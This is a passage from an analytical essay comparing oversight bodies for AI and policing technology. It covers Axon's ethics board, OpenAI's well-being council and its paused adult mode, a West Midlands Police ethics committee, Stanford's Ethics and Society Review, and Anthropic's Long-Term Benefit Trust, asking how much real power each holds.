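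Axon had never promised to stay out of face recognition permanently, and better accuracy would be a legitimate reason to reconsider. However, the board had publicly set out what the technology should achieve before anyone used it on a body camera. A company that thinks it has met such conditions could ask the people who wrote them to check, but by 2025 most of those people had been gone from the board for three years.

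Meanwhile, Axon had started selling Draft One, which uses body camera audio to write the first draft of a police report. The officer has to review and sign it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found in 2025 that the software did not keep the original draft. Nobody can compare the draft with the signed report, so a police force can't measure how often its officers correct the AI.

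### OpenAI's advisers and "adult mode"

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced the company's council of outside advisers on 14 October. The members study subjects such as child development, mental health and how people relate to technology. Their role was to advise and ask questions, and OpenAI acknowledged the limits of that role, writing, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

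A few hours later, the chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica. Altman had not warned the company's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. The new council probably didn't have much chance to discuss the plan first.

| Date | What happened |
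|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI introduces the council, and Altman announces erotica for adults |
| January 2026 | OpenAI briefs the council, which unanimously objects |
| Early March 2026 | OpenAI postpones the launch, which it had planned for the first quarter |
| Late March 2026 | The *Financial Times* reports that the feature is on hold indefinitely |
| September 2026 | The feature still has no launch date |

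The advisers objected that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that minors would find ways to access them. One cited users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that the council has eight members. The version of OpenAI's announcement online in June 2026 lists six, without explaining the difference.

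The company also had technical problems. At one point its system for estimating users' ages classified about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be 12 million people. If one in ten of them asked for erotica, the system would have let 1.2 million minors have it. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. Staff were struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of abuse.

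OpenAI publicly gave a different reason for the March delay. According to Engadget, it said it wanted to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users". The Decoder reports that it also cited internal concerns and technical difficulties as factors. OpenAI still intended to release the feature.

By the end of the month, OpenAI had paused its plan for an adult mode. Employees and investors had raised concerns about the effect of sexual AI content on society, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. OpenAI wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision, as Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports. In the same week it also shut down its video app Sora, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff,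 investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”* (2026) connects the pause with competition from Anthropic and Google.

The council's advice was evidently not enough by itself, because OpenAI didn't stop in January. Business priorities explain the timing better, since the company dropped another product in the same week. But they don't explain why OpenAI would want research on emotional attachment, which is close to what the council had warned about. Technical trouble would justify a delay until the age checks improved, but it isn't an obvious reason for an indefinite hold.

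Most plausibly, the feature had become risky and difficult when OpenAI was looking for things to cut, and the advisers' warning added to the risk. The warning may have mattered more after newspapers reported it, because investors could then see what critics would quote if something went wrong. Outsiders can't prove any of this, and OpenAI's own explanations don't settle it, because a company has reasons to cite other priorities rather than say its advisers were right.

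On 6 September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that OpenAI had set no date for the adult content feature and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. The advisers have the outcome they wanted for now, but OpenAI can still release the feature without asking them.

OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August 2026, less than a year after joining, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026). Several other prominent people had left in the preceding weeks. With her departure, OpenAI lost someone who knew its ethics work from the inside, but this is not evidence that OpenAI overruled her, since people leave jobs for many reasons.

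### A police committee with public minutes

Outsiders know about the OpenAI council's objection only because somebody told a newspaper, but West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham, has a committee whose advice anyone can read. The force and the region's elected Police and Crime Commissioner set it up in 2019 to review software that the force's data scientists wanted to build. The committee can recommend that a project go ahead, go ahead with changes or stop, or it can ask for more information, but the chief constable makes the decision.

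In 2020 the committee considered Most Serious Violence, a system meant to predict who would commit a gun or knife offence within the next two years. The developers had reported accuracy of up to 75%, but the figure fell below 20% after they found and corrected a coding error. The committee unanimously rejected the system, and the developers stopped work on it in that form, as *Wired* reported that August.

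The system might well have been abandoned even without the committee's objection, because the developers had found the error themselves and few police forces would want a tool that was wrong more than four times out of five. As with adult mode, there was a serious technical problem as well as an objection, so it's unclear what the objection would have achieved alone. A better test would be a system that worked well and that the force badly wanted, but that the committee thought unfair.

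Because the documents were public, journalists could still report how far the accuracy had fallen, and other forces could learn from the result before buying or building something similar. A company's internal board would normally keep such a result private.

Minutes record the changes a committee asked for but are less informative about whether those changes reached the officers who use the software. Somebody has to check that separately. If the committee approved 20 projects with conditions, both the minutes and a count of approvals and rejections would look the same whether the force met the conditions in ten projects or in all 20.

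### Stanford's condition for research money

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review began with a programme that funds AI research at the university. The programme doesn't release the money until researchers have completed the review. Applicants have to describe the harm their project could do to society and how they would reduce it. The programme first selects proposals on their merits, then a panel from several disciplines reads the ethics statements and may ask for changes.

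Ordinary university ethics committees mostly protect the people who take part in a study. They wouldn't usually object that a government might later use a face recognition project against protesters, because those protesters aren't participants. The Stanford panel exists to raise that kind of problem.

In 2021, Michael Bernstein and colleagues described the panel's first year. It reviewed 41 proposals and in the end refused none. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

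The board seems unlikely to be a rubber stamp, even though it refuses nothing, because researchers can't spend their grants until the panel is satisfied. That gives them a good reason to make changes rather than wait for a refusal. Still, the 58% comes from the researchers' own survey answers, and it is easy to say that ethics made a difference.

The panel also has an easier task than a corporate board. A university loses little if a small research project starts a month late, whereas a company that delays may lose customers to a rival. The panel's control is strongest before the grant begins, because researchers who find a more troubling use for their work in the second year already have the money.

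### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust doesn't review products, and its power lies in electing most of the company's directors.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, says that Anthropic's founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and wanted the company's governance to account for this. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust's members as "financially disinterested", so they should not gain from a launch that goes ahead too early.

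The arrangement became more complicated when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the new division of votes.

| Class of share | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors |
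| A | Public investors, among others | The remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

The public can't outvote the founders, however many shares it buys. If a majority of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders' share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

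If the trustees think Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model, they can't forbid the release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They can try to persuade the directors they chose, and replace those who disagree. If the trust's directors then outvote the others, the board can order the chief executive to stop the release, or dismiss him. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, which probably refers to this indirect route.

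One of the route's several weak points is that the trust can lose its majority if its seats aren't filled. In early October 2026, one of its four seats on the seven-member board was vacant (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

Trustees also need to find out about a danger early enough to act. A model can be ready for release within weeks, and the trustees have other work. The chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. The other two are Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They are well qualified to judge whether a company is well run, but they would have to rely heavily on others to judge whether a particular model is safe. Mowshowitz (2026)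 similarly regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

The board does have a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust chose both, so it is more likely to hear about a problem if the staff who find it tell the committee.

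### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's power also depends on who can take it away. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique written before the filing, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The agreement governing the trust was still not public in October 2026. loops found that under the company's charter at the time, converting the trust's share into ordinary shares required the consent of both the trust and large majorities of several classes of stock. But loops presumed that the agreement gives a large majority of shareholders some way to dissolve the trust.

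As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the new structure lets the founders and employees together overrule the trust through the founders' share and the employees' Class E shares.

There is a reasonable case for such a check, because trustees can make mistakes too, and a body that nobody can remove could damage the company and its mission for decades. According to KSL, Anthropic says its provisions for changed circumstances are meant to provide "long-term flexibility". Directors would have to respect the company's public benefit purpose even if someone else got hold of the trust's share.

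However, the founders and employees are also the people the trust is most likely to disagree with. OpenAI's board lost such a disagreement in 2023. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, Altman was chief executive again and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board had the formal authority to dismiss him but not the real authority to make the decision last.

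OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023, but they prevailed because the company would have been worth little without them. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees would have both that leverage and a legal way to use it, as long as the founders were on their side. The employees might side with the trust instead. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI, and some of them could be the first to tell the trustees that something is wrong. But they also own stock, and a cancelled release could lower its value.

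Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would still hold if the company missed a revenue target. That is a good test for others too. The published accounts of the filing describe what the trust could do, but a decision it had blocked would be much stronger evidence.

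### Comparing the cases

| Body | Power over the decision | Access to information | What the public could see | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | Advice | Never met | Its members, then its closure | Google could close it at will |
| Axon's board | Advice | Reviewed the trial, but heard late about the schools plan | Reports and a public objection | Axon paid the members |
| OpenAI's council | Advice | Briefed after OpenAI had decided to go ahead | A leaked objection | OpenAI chose the members |
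| West Midlands committee | Advice | Saw what the developers submitted | Papers and minutes | Set up by the force and an elected official |
| Stanford's panel | Researchers must complete its review to get their money | Researchers' own statements | Totals in a published study | Part of the university |
| Anthropic's trust | Elects most directors | Largely through those directors | The filing, but not the trust agreement | Trustees have no financial interest |

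Only the Stanford panel controls something that the people under review need before they can start. This may be a better form of power than the right to dismiss a chief executive, because it can be used every week without much disruption. A trustee who is 60% sure that a release is too risky might hesitate to cause a crisis at a company worth more than a trillion dollars, but a reviewer who is equally sure can ask for another month of tests.

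Timing explains much of what happened to the advisory boards. Axon's board had its clearest success with face recognition, when the company had not yet announced a product. OpenAI's council gave its opinion three months after the chief executive had publicly promised the feature, so following the advice would have meant an embarrassing retreat.

The effect of funding on a board's independence is harder to assess. Axon paid its board members $15,000 a year, and most of them still voted against its drone and then gave up the income. But that is a small sum for a law professor. Someone whose salary depends on a board seat might behave differently, and none of these six bodies provides a comparison.

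Axon went ahead after a private vote and paused after a public outcry. OpenAI put adult mode on indefinite hold only after newspapers had reported its advisers' opposition. These cases don't establish that publicity works where private advice fails, because outsiders could only have heard about conflicts that became public. The table omits companies that quietly dropped a product after a private objection and companies that ignored their boards without anyone leaking it. Six well-known bodies therefore can't be used to work out how often objections succeed.

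These cases also can't show whether the objections were right. Nobody knows how many people adult mode would have harmed, or how many lonely adults might have been glad of it, because OpenAI didn't release it. Courts similarly can't learn what jailed defendants would have done if released. A board could therefore be too cautious for years without finding out. Small trials with close monitoring can supply some of the missing evidence, but a board that objects to a Taser drone may well object to a trial of it too.
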